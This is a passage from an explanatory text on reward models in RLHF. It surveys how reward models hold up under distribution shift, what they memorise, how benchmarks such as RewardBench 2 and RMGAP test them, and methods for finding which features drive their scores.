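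Better annotators don't remove shortcut features either. Suppose experts replace the annotators in the opening example and pick the accurate response 99% of the time. The length rule now matches about 79 labels instead of 74, because the experts make fewer mistakes in the 80 pairs where the accurate response is also longer. The accuracy rule improves from 90 to 99, so its lead over the length rule grows from 16 labels to about 20. Suppose instead that the developers keep the original annotators but choose the pairs so that the accurate response is shorter in half of them. The accuracy rule still matches 90 labels, but the length rule matches only 50, so the lead is 40.

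## What carries over to unseen prompts

A reward model that has partly learned to pick the longer response will also do well on new prompts, as long as the longer responses to them tend to be better. If users start asking for one-line answers, it will do badly. How much of a reward model's accuracy carries over therefore depends on what is new:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompt, but not its kind | One more request for a cover letter |
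| The subject or language | French questions, after training on English ones |
| The writer of the responses | A language model released after the annotators finished |
| The standard stated in the prompt | "Explain this to a ten-year-old in two sentences" |

A difference of any of these kinds between training and use is called a distribution shift. Small shifts reduce accuracy only a little. InstructGPT's reward model, for instance, was 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting the choices of annotators it had not learned from. Other shifts reduce accuracy more, and a model's accuracy under one kind of shift is weak evidence of its accuracy under the others.

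### Translated prompts and responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed the prompts and the responses separately. They took a small open reward model that had learned from Stiennon and colleagues' English summaries of Reddit posts. Then they machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German:

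| Post | Summaries | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Translating the post lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. Part of the larger drop may come from the translation itself, which can make a good summary harder to tell from a slightly worse one. The experiment used a single model from 2023, so the exact figures probably don't hold for current reward models.

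The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the text at random. Even when the posts were completely random, accuracy dropped less than they expected. The model must have scored the summaries partly on their own features, perhaps how fluent or detailed they were, because if it had only compared each summary with the post, it would have done no better than chance.

Could the scores themselves reveal that a pair is unfamiliar? LeVine and colleagues tried the formula

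−log(e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B))

which is high when both responses score low. It ranked a pair with translated summaries above an ordinary pair 73% of the time, and a pair with only the post translated 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One weakness is that the formula depends on the level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free for every prompt.

### The part of the margin that needs the prompt

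If a reward model can do fairly well with a meaningless prompt, some of its score margin doesn't depend on the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, make this precise by splitting the margin between two responses into two parts:

margin(x, A, B) = prompt-free part(A, B) + prompt-related part(x, A, B)

The prompt-free part is what the reward model's preference between responses A and B would be without the prompt. The prompt-related part is what the prompt adds to that preference.

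Suppose A is a detailed explanation of how vaccines work and B is a one-sentence answer. Two thirds of the prompts on this subject ask for an explanation, and the rest ask for a single sentence. As a simple stand-in for the prompt-free part, take the average margin over all these prompts:

| Prompt asks for | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part | Margin | Predicted chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
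| An explanation | 1.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 88% |
| One sentence | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |

When a prompt asks for one sentence, this reward model's margin drops from 2.0 to 0.5, but it still scores the long explanation higher. On a test set with the same mix of prompts, it would be right two thirds of the time. If every new prompt asked for one sentence, it would always be wrong.

The prompt-free part of the reward carries over to every new prompt because it doesn't depend on the prompt. This is useful for qualities that are good almost anywhere, such as correct grammar. It is harmful when the better response depends on the request, or when the learned preference is for a shortcut feature such as length. The prompt-related part can correct such errors, but only if the network recognises what an unfamiliar prompt requires and gives that enough weight.

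Ordinary training doesn't control which part of the margin grows. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the total margin in favour of the chosen response increases, even if the model ignores the prompt and compares only the responses. Mao and colleagues therefore prioritise training pairs with a small prompt-free part, where the model has to use the prompt to tell which response is better.

### Prompts that ask for a particular style

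Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test reward models on prompts that call for different styles. They started from existing prompts in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each one, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. Another model then compared the four and wrote a new prompt for each, meant to fit only that response. In one example, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, which gives 1,097 sets of four responses and twelve prompts.

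Each response in an RMGAP set is the right answer to its own prompts and the wrong answer to the other nine. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way each time, so it would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best response exactly 25% of the time. Any accuracy above these levels therefore has to come from the model's use of the prompt, not from the prompt-free part of the margin.

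The best of 24 reward models and AI judges reached 70.0% on pairs, and the best result when choosing among four responses was 49.3%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, picked the right response 46.6% of the time. So these models use the prompt, but on more than half of the requests they still score a response in the wrong style highest.

Zhou and Li also count how often a model ranks the four responses identically for all three wordings of a request. A model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so this measure is informative only together with accuracy. Models that return a score generally balanced consistency and accuracy better than AI judges that write or output a verdict.

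The method of scoring mattered as much as the model. The chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right on 66.8% of pairs when Zhou and Li used it as a verifier, but on only 43.8% when it rated each response separately. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the model did worse than guessing, because a tie counts as an error and a model that rates on a coarse scale will often give two responses the same rating.

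Language models wrote all the prompts and responses in RMGAP. AI reviewers checked them, and people inspected a random 20%. Some requests may therefore be more artificial than real ones, or fit more than one response. However, *RewardBench 2*, described below, uses human prompts and gives a similar result. Some of its requests add a condition that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u". Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 66.3% of the time when only one of four responses met the condition, and 98.4% of the time when only one stayed on topic.

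### What reward models memorise

Why would a model trained on many thousands of prompts rely so much on the response? One possible reason is that simple rules about responses explain most of the training labels, and the network can memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated this with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For each preference pair, it is

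average P(chosen over rejected) when the pair is in training − average P(chosen over rejected) when the pair is held out

P is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. A pair's memorisation score is the average P for models that trained on the pair minus the average P for models that didn't. If these averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the score is 0.55, and the models get the pair right only if they trained on it. Averages of 0.95 and 0.93 give a score of 0.02, because the models would have predicted the choice anyway. Averages of 0.30 and 0.28 also give a score of 0.02, but the models get that pair wrong either way. The researchers therefore analyse the two averages separately as well as their difference.

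They used PRISM, with 57,900 pairs, and the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000. From each dataset they drew 25 random subsets and trained a reward model on each, starting from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and held out of the other five. They kept each participant's pairs together, so a held-out pair always came from a person and a conversation absent from that model's training data.

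Most pairs needed little memorisation, because the models predicted the choice well whether or not they had trained on it. To find out how the others differed, the researchers had AI models label every response on 84 features, including length, politeness and whether it refused the request. They then trained a small network to predict each pair's memorisation score from these features and information about the participants and responses. The network accounted for 39% of the variation in scores in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

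#### Easy pairs

Reward models memorised pairs most when the participant had a strong preference. If a reward model had trained on a pair in PRISM, it predicted the participant's choice more confidently when the gap between their ratings of the two responses was larger. On held-out pairs, the gap made almost no difference unless it was extreme.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation. They argue that a good reward model would judge obvious cases by general rules and reserve memorization for subtle or controversial ones. Training doesn't encourage this, because the loss keeps falling as the margin on an already correct pair grows.

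For PRISM, however, the researchers added the participants' rating gaps to the training loss, which built in some connection between the gap and the models' confidence on training pairs. They found the same pattern for Community Alignment without doing this, but its participants only picked a favourite, so the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from other people's judgments of the same responses. The ideal they describe is also debatable, because memorising a controversial choice may only store one person's taste, which doesn't help in judging prompts from somebody else.

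#### Traces of how the dataset was made

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models learned to prefer responses from the language models that usually won, apparently recognising them by style, and memorised the exceptions. When one of these language models lost to a usually less popular one, the reward models did somewhat worse on the pair if they had trained on it and much worse if they hadn't.

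This works within PRISM, where the language models that the reward models favour are also the ones people favour. It may fail on responses from a new language model. A new model that writes like a popular one could score well whatever the content, and a better model could score badly because its style is unfamiliar. The researchers held out participants, not language models, so the PRISM results don't show how large this error would be. They recommend holding out language models in future tests. Until then, the 6.6 points lost on translated summaries are only a rough indication of how much worse reward models can do on unfamiliar responses.

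All the Community Alignment responses came from a single language model, so there was no author to recognise. Instead, one of the best predictors was information about the participants. Reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, held to bring in more people with less education, but they didn't differ from the rest in their English or their choice of topics. The models had apparently memorised something about this group, though it isn't clear what.

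#### Simple rules applied too widely

Most of the 84 features had a stronger effect on held-out pairs than on training pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as overgeneralisation, in which the reward models learn a rule that is usually right, memorise the training pairs that break it, and apply the rule to any new pair.

The clearest example of what carries over is a preference for longer, more complex responses. The models predicted the annotator's choice without having seen the pair when the chosen response was the more complex one, but often needed to memorise the pair when it was the simpler one. A separate analysis with a sparse autoencoder found the same pattern in PRISM. Many of the pairs with the highest memorisation scores had a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word.

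The models also readily predicted that people would choose a response that did what the user asked, but had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal. New harmful requests are therefore risky, because the general rule favours compliance and the models have no memorised exception to override it. Not every suspected rule showed up. Features related to flattery had little overall effect, and the models were worse at predicting when people would choose a response that accepted the user's framing without question.

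#### How far the results reach

A 1-billion-parameter reward model is very small, and a larger base model might represent the prompt well enough to need fewer simple rules. The researchers repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. Its results correlated strongly with those of the smaller model and led to the same conclusions. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on held-out pairs. The researchers do not claim that their conclusions hold for models above 10 billion parameters.

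Each held-out average comes from only five models, so the memorisation score of any single pair is imprecise. The links to features are associations, and the researchers note that they would have to intervene inside the network to show causation.

They also deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although validation accuracy was best after one. The extra passes lowered it from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stops after one pass should see less memorisation, but extra passes are not unusual. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for *RewardBench 2*, and eight of the best 18 were trained for two passes.

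### New subjects and unpublished prompts

Older tests of reward models mostly reuse prompts from public benchmarks, which developers may have trained on, directly or indirectly. To avoid this, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* from previously unpublished, real conversations with chatbots. In most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

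At least part of this drop, which Verhoeven and colleagues cite as an effect of removing familiar prompts, comes from the test's format. The original test had two responses per prompt, and the new one has four. A model that beats each wrong response 90% of the time beats all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time if its errors are independent, a drop of 17 points. Errors usually aren't independent, since a good response with an unusually low score loses to several others at once, so the actual drop from the format is smaller. RMGAP gives an idea of its size, because the same model gets 70.0% on pairs and 49.2% on sets of four. Malik and colleagues also chose harder tasks. It is unknown how many of the 20 points are due to unseen prompts.

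Scores on the two versions of RewardBench were closely related among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, but less so among existing public models. The researchers take this as a possible sign that developers had been choosing models by their scores on the original version. The public models could also have been closer together in quality, which would weaken any correlation.

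Their own models give better evidence on subjects. They trained reward models on two datasets, separately and together. One was Tülu 3's, with about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The other was the smaller Skywork dataset, selected from existing collections. For models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Task | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both |
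|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting factual errors | 75.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 |
| Spotting off-topic answers | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Refusing or complying correctly | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Obeying precise conditions | 45.0 | 38.1 | 44.4 |

Training on the weaker dataset for each category lowered scores by 13 points on factual errors and 16 on off-topic answers. Training on both datasets preserved most of the better score in each category. In mathematics, the data mattered less than the base model. A reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.6%, higher than one built on a Llama model ten times larger.

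A mismatch between training prompts and later prompts can also matter when developers use a reward model's score to train a policy. Malik and colleagues trained a policy on the Tülu prompts with each of 17 reward models. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine standard tests. Most of the decent reward models raised it to around 60, even though their scores on *RewardBench 2* ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The gains were much smaller with a reward model trained only on Skywork data, and smaller still when the reward model and the policy had different starting models. Skywork's labels also differ from Tülu's, so the mismatch in prompts isn't the only possible cause.

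In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. They consider AI judges that write out an explanation more robust than models that only return a score. Their evidence is nine comparisons, from two groups of researchers, in which a judge and a scoring model built on the same base helped to select answers. Judges did better in all nine, by an average of 4.7 points on the five familiar tasks and 5.4 on the four unfamiliar ones. That small difference is little evidence that judges lose less when the task is new.

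### Testing models where they disagree

Any fixed test covers only the prompts somebody thought to include. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead search a large pool for the cases where two reward models disagree most, and collect judgments only on those.

They took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, had a language model rewrite them into new and harder versions, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored everything. Since each has its own scale, the researchers rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1. The disagreement between two models on a pair of responses is then the difference between their margins:

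disagreement = |(s_1(A) − s_1(B)) − (s_2(A) − s_2(B))|

If the first model scores response A at 0.8 and response B at 0.3, and the second scores them at 0.4 and 0.6, the disagreement is |0.5 − (−0.2)| = 0.7. For each of the 45 match-ups between models, the researchers kept the ten response pairs with the most disagreement. They used an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide which response in each pair was better, and the Bradley-Terry model to turn the wins into a ranking.

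The ranking was nearly the same in five runs with different prompts, whereas randomly selected pairs gave unstable rankings. On a sample of 200 pairs, the judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. But the order differs sharply from *RewardBench 2*. These four models, all with 8 billion parameters, took part in all three tests, and the figures are in per cent:

| Reward model | *RewardBench 2* | RMGAP, best of four | Agreement with the judge in the competition |
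|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 46.6 | 24.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 49.2 | 37.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 42.1 | 44.1 |

The model with the highest score on *RewardBench 2* came last of the ten models. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed tests may overestimate how robust that model is.

The agreement rate of 24.9% covers only the pairs of responses on which the model disagreed most with its rivals, so it isn't an accuracy on ordinary prompts. On each pair, two models prefer different responses and the judge must side with one of them, so one model's gain is the other's loss. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%. A model could judge nearly all prompts well and still rank near the bottom if it was usually wrong on those few pairs.

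The rescaling may also affect the outcome. When a reward model gives one or two extreme scores, rescaling squeezes its other scores together, which makes its margins small. Its match-ups then consist mostly of pairs on which its opponent was very confident. Differences in taste could also matter. In one published case, two answers both correct the myth that lemmings jump off cliffs in groups. The Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and the judge preferred the more comprehensive one, which is not clearly a failure.

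The small model from 2023 that LeVine and colleagues tested on translations finished eighth in the competition, ahead of the model that leads *RewardBench 2*. It seems unlikely that the small model generalises better in any broad sense, so the competition is more convincing as a way to find specific cases where a reward model fails than as a ranking of how well reward models generalise.

Luo and colleagues also used it to find training data. They fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 such pairs and report that its *RewardBench 2* average rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. However, the six scores they list for the fine-tuned model average 58.0%. Its accuracy rose by 4.5 points on mathematics but fell by 5.4 points on off-topic answers.

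### Explicit and implicit rewards

All the scores so far come from a separate output layer or from an AI judge. A policy trained with Direct Preference Optimization can also act as a reward model. Its score, called the implicit reward, measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does. A separate output layer and an implicit reward can learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss, yet they may score new responses differently.

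*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) approaches such differences by calculating how a training step on one preference pair changes the score of another response. The calculation is short for an explicit reward model if only the weights of its output layer change. One step on a pair changes the score of a new response y′ to a new prompt x′ by

η g × h(x′, y′) · (h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected))

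where η is the step size, g is the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome, and h is the hidden state. The dot stands for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives a large value when the lists are similar. The new response's score therefore rises if its hidden state resembles that of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. Two answers with the same meaning tend to have similar hidden states even if they share few words, so what the model learns about one carries over to the other.

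The implicit reward depends more on the exact words. Suppose a user asks whether 7 is a prime number, and the policy gives "Yes" and "Correct" a probability of 0.30 each as the first word. The annotator's chosen response begins with "Yes", and training raises its probability to 0.40. If all other words shrink in proportion, "Correct" drops to 0.26. With β at 1, the reward for "Yes" rises by log(0.40 / 0.30) = 0.29 and the reward for "Correct" falls by 0.15, although the two words mean the same here. Real training also changes the hidden states, which can partly offset this effect by spreading some of the increase to words with similar meanings.

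RMGAP allows a fairly direct comparison, since Tülu 3 includes both an explicit reward model and a policy trained with Direct Preference Optimization, each with 8 billion parameters and based on Llama 3.1. In per cent:

| Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 62.7 | 55.4 | 50 |
| Best of four | 39.3 | 31.1 | 25 |

The explicit model scored higher than the implicit reward in all four domains, by 5 points in reasoning and 9 in safety. The implicit reward did not score far above a model that ignores the prompt. This is only one matched comparison, and RMGAP has no familiar prompts, so it can't show whether the implicit reward loses more than the explicit model on new prompts or is worse on all prompts.

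A policy that is weak at judging responses can still generate good ones. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a Tülu policy trained with Direct Preference Optimization averaged 60.3 on the nine standard tests, about the same as the policies trained by reinforcement learning with decent explicit reward models.

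## Methods for finding what a reward model responds to

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model agrees with the annotators' labels, and models can reach the same agreement for different reasons. For example, a rule that always picks the longer response can match about as many labels as a real reward model does. Pairwise accuracy therefore can't show that a reward model favors accurate responses, or any other particular quality.

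Researchers have several ways of looking for the reason. The table lists them roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest:

| Method | What researchers do | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Compare scores with labels on new pairs | The model agrees with annotators | A shortcut feature can produce the same agreement |
| Regression on named features | Fit a weight to each feature of the responses | Some features go with higher scores | A feature nobody listed may be responsible |
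| Counterfactual pairs | Change one property of a response and score it again | The edit changes the score | The edit may change other properties too |
| Learned explainer | Train a language model to propose reasons, then test them with edits | A proposed reason predicts which way edits move the score | The edits have the same weakness, and tiny changes may count as successes |
| Changing internal features | Remove or rescale a feature inside the model | The score depends on that feature | The feature's name may be wrong |

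### Relating scores to named features

A regression can explain a reward model's scores in the same way that Sharma and colleagues explained annotators' choices. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, did this for two small open reward models with 435 million parameters each. The first had learned from three other datasets, and the second from those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked every HH-RLHF response for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted

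score = baseline for the prompt + β_1 × feature 1 + … + β_19 × feature 19 + error

where each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. The separate baseline for each prompt means that the weights come from differences between two responses to the same prompt.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the weight of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the weight of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a harmless response and a harmful one match on the other 18 features, the harmless one has a 30% chance of being preferred before the training and an 89% chance after it.

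The weights are only associations. If harmless responses also contain fewer spelling mistakes, and nobody listed spelling as a feature, the weight for harmlessness will include the reward for good spelling. The labels can also be unreliable. Revel and colleagues found that some changed when a different AI model assigned them. Movva and colleagues extracted features from datasets without relying on a list, but those features describe the preferences in the data, and a reward model may learn something else.

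The second reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs, although it had trained on that dataset. Some of the labels on these pairs may be mistakes. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. But the AI models may also share a bias that the annotators don't have, and GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs.

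Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the dataset to change its tone but not its meaning. The second reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only changes in positive sentiment had a statistically significant link to new errors, and the link was weak. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds of an error rose by a factor of 1.13. This test goes beyond association because the researchers changed the text and scored it again.

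### Changing one property of a response

To find out whether a reward model responds to a property, researchers would ideally compare two versions of each response that differ in nothing else:

effect = average of [r(x, y with the property) − r(x, y without it)]

Nobody can produce perfect pairs of responses that differ in only one property. Language models can rewrite thousands of responses, but they also make unrequested changes. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when told to change only one other property.

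Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting every response twice. Suppose a response has the property. A language model rewrites it to remove the property, then rewrites the result to put the property back. The researchers discard the original score and compare only the two rewrites, which have both had their typos corrected. If Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y that has the property and Re(y, 0) is one that lacks it, the estimate for a single response is

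- r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the property
- r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't

The average over all responses is the estimated effect. In both cases, the version with the property comes first in the subtraction.

The researchers tested the method on a property that shouldn't matter, which is whether a film review begins with a vowel. They planted typos only in the reviews that did. Two of these reviews received the following scores:

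| | Begins with a vowel, has typos | Begins with a consonant, no typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| First rewrite | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Second rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Effect of the vowel, one rewrite | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Effect of the vowel, two rewrites | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The original version of the first review scores 2.0 lower than one rewrite (−7.6 against −5.6) because the rewrite removed its typos. Comparing only these two would wrongly suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward. Comparing the two rewrites gives a difference of 0. In the second review, GPT-4o made a different kind of unwanted edit. It changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the review begin with a vowel, and then changed that to "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain "ex", so it can't affect the difference between them.

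In general, suppose a score is the sum of a part that depends on the property and a part that depends on everything the rewriter might alter. Call the first part v with the property and u without it. Call the second part e₀ in the original, e₁ after one rewrite and e₂ after two. For a response that starts with the property, the estimates are

one rewrite: (v + e₀) − (u + e₁) = (v − u) + (e₀ − e₁)

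two rewrites: (v + e₂) − (u + e₁) = (v − u) + (e₂ − e₁)

The true effect is v − u. The error e₂ − e₁ averages to zero if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions. It doesn't if, for example, the rewriter corrects typos when it makes a response more formal but adds some when it makes the response more casual. The derivation also assumes that the two parts add up, which fails if a typo lowers the reward more in a formal answer than in a casual one.

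As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from one rewrite moved away from zero. So did the estimate from the simplest method, which compares the average score of reviews that begin with a vowel with the average for the rest. In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, and chose the reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The estimate from two rewrites stayed the same, while the estimate from the simple comparison changed as the correlation grew.

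On several real reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, the simple comparison gave a much larger effect of length than rewriting each response twice did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" others have reported may be mainly a product of the simple comparison. Checking for this is affordable, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

The result still depends on how the rewriter interprets the instruction. "Make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" lead to different edits, so the results measure different properties. No objective test can confirm that a rewrite changed the intended property, so the researchers recommend reading a sample of the rewrites.

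Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If shortening responses raises the score on half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the estimated effect is zero, although the reward model responds strongly to length. The effect of adding a property to responses that lack it can differ from the effect of removing it from responses that have it, and the method can estimate the two separately.

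### Training a model to propose reasons

Testing a property by rewriting responses requires someone to name the property first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to suggest properties. Given a prompt, two responses and which of them the reward model scored higher, the language model proposes reasons for the higher score, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

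The explainer first learns to imitate reasons that GPT-4o wrote for about 4,800 pairs of responses. In the second stage of training, it proposes several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, and another language model tests every reason with two edits. One edit adds the behaviour the reason describes to the lower-scoring response, and the other removes it from the higher-scoring response. A reason passes if the reward model's score rises after the first edit and falls after the second. Direct Preference Optimization then trains the explainer to favour reasons like those that passed over reasons like those that failed.

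The researchers tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three reasons for each. One baseline was GPT-4o, which proposed its own reasons. The other was Contrastive Explanations, a method by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that takes its reasons from a fixed list of attributes. The table gives the percentage of reasons that passed both edits, with an explainer built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

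| Reward model explained | Contrastive Explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer, first stage only | Explainer, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

The small explainer outperforms GPT-4o because of the second stage, which uses the reward model's reactions. Its advantage was smallest on RM-Mistral-7B, at about 6 points on average over three training runs. But more than half of the proposed reasons failed at least one of the two edits. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of the reasons would pass. This is only a rough baseline, because almost any edit that damages a good response will lower its score, whatever the proposed reason.

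The test also counts any score change in the right direction as a success, however small. In one published example, the question is "Why are waves always on land?" and the proposed reason is that the better response invites the user to specify the type of wave. Adding such an invitation to the worse response raised its score by 2.5, while removing it from the better one lowered the score by only 0.3, yet both count as successes. The first edit also replaced an odd question about water waves on the moon, so deleting that question may account for part of the 2.5 increase.

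Another example is "Why can cattle fly?", where the proposed reason is that the better response answers directly before giving context. The worse response contained the muddled claim that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly". The editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of it, and the score rose by 2.7, but this edit also supplied the clear correct answer the response had lacked. In the better response, the editor moved the correct answer to the end, and the score fell by 1.3. This is cleaner evidence because the edit kept the correct answer.

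AI models carried out nearly all of this evaluation. GPT-5-mini made the edits for the test, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini separately rated a sample of such edits at more than 9 out of 10 on average for changing little else. The pass rates come from the reward model's own scores, so they don't depend on a judge's opinion of the reason. However, they are reliable only if the edits change little else, which only AI models checked.

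He and colleagues also combined the reasons for 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B. One is for plain answers with little digression, and another is for answers that add background and wider implications beyond the question. The model may have both preferences, on different prompts, but the list doesn't show when each applies, so we can't use it to predict how the model will score a new pair.

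### Features inside the model

A sparse autoencoder, which Movva and colleagues used on text embeddings, can also break a reward model's hidden state into features. Researchers can then switch off one feature without changing the response, which is more precise than editing the text.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum post, used sparse autoencoders to find the features with the largest estimated influence on the score of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. It then removed these features and ran the model again. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02 but didn't change the score of the rejected response, where the feature wasn't active. The reward model also gave "France's capital is Paris" a higher score when "Thank you. No problem!" followed it, and removing the features for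 these phrases eliminated much of the gain.

These tests are causal, but the features didn't account for all of the model's preferences. For example, the model strongly disliked web addresses even after the author removed the five most influential features for parts of an address. The dislike seems to have come from the training data. A reader counted the pairs in which only one response contained "https://" and found that this response lost 940 times and won 199 times. The reward model was old and weak, and the author studied only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score margins, so these particular preferences provide little evidence about current models.

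Another reader asked whether finding what a reward model responds to requires a sparse autoencoder, since one could notice that many high-scoring responses contain "thank you" and add it to other responses to see whether their scores rise. The author replied that features also reveal side effects of such edits. For example, someone who shortens a response may delete its final full stop without noticing, and a feature for punctuation would show that.

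#### SARM: features built into the score

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model, which they call SARM. They cut a language model off halfway through its layers, pass the hidden state at the last token through the autoencoder, and compute the score directly from the features:

r(x, y) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + … + w_M z_M

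Here z_i is how active feature i is, and w_i is its weight. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, there are 65,536 features, but at most 192 are active for any response, so a person could in principle inspect every term that contributes to the score.

The design didn't make the model less accurate. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6% on *RewardBench 2*, and replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4%. The 73.6% score was the best in the researchers' comparison, which didn't include Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model that scores higher.

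The meanings of the features are less certain. GPT-4o named each feature based on passages in which it was active. It named feature 60427, which has a positive weight, "ethical considerations". But one of the three published passages for that feature is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which would fit a feature for polite closing lines better. GPT-4o named another feature "derogatory and offensive", though its published passages include advice to live frugally and use aliases. The layers below the autoencoder also keep changing while the reward model trains, so a feature that starts with one clear meaning may lose it by the end.

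The researchers ran a causal test on one feature, the one most closely associated with safe responses, by multiplying its weight by a constant. The scores of good responses to safety prompts shifted upwards, and the scores of all other responses hardly changed. Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Multiplying w_i by c changes the score by (c − 1) w_i z_i, so the score must change wherever the feature is active and nowhere else. The experiment shows that this feature is active mostly in good responses to safety prompts, but it doesn't test GPT-4o's names for the thousands of other features.

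#### SAFER: features of an existing reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, apply a sparse autoencoder to a reward model that has already learned from about 102,000 safety comparisons. To find relevant features among 16,384, they add up each feature's activity over all chosen responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻), and calculate

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

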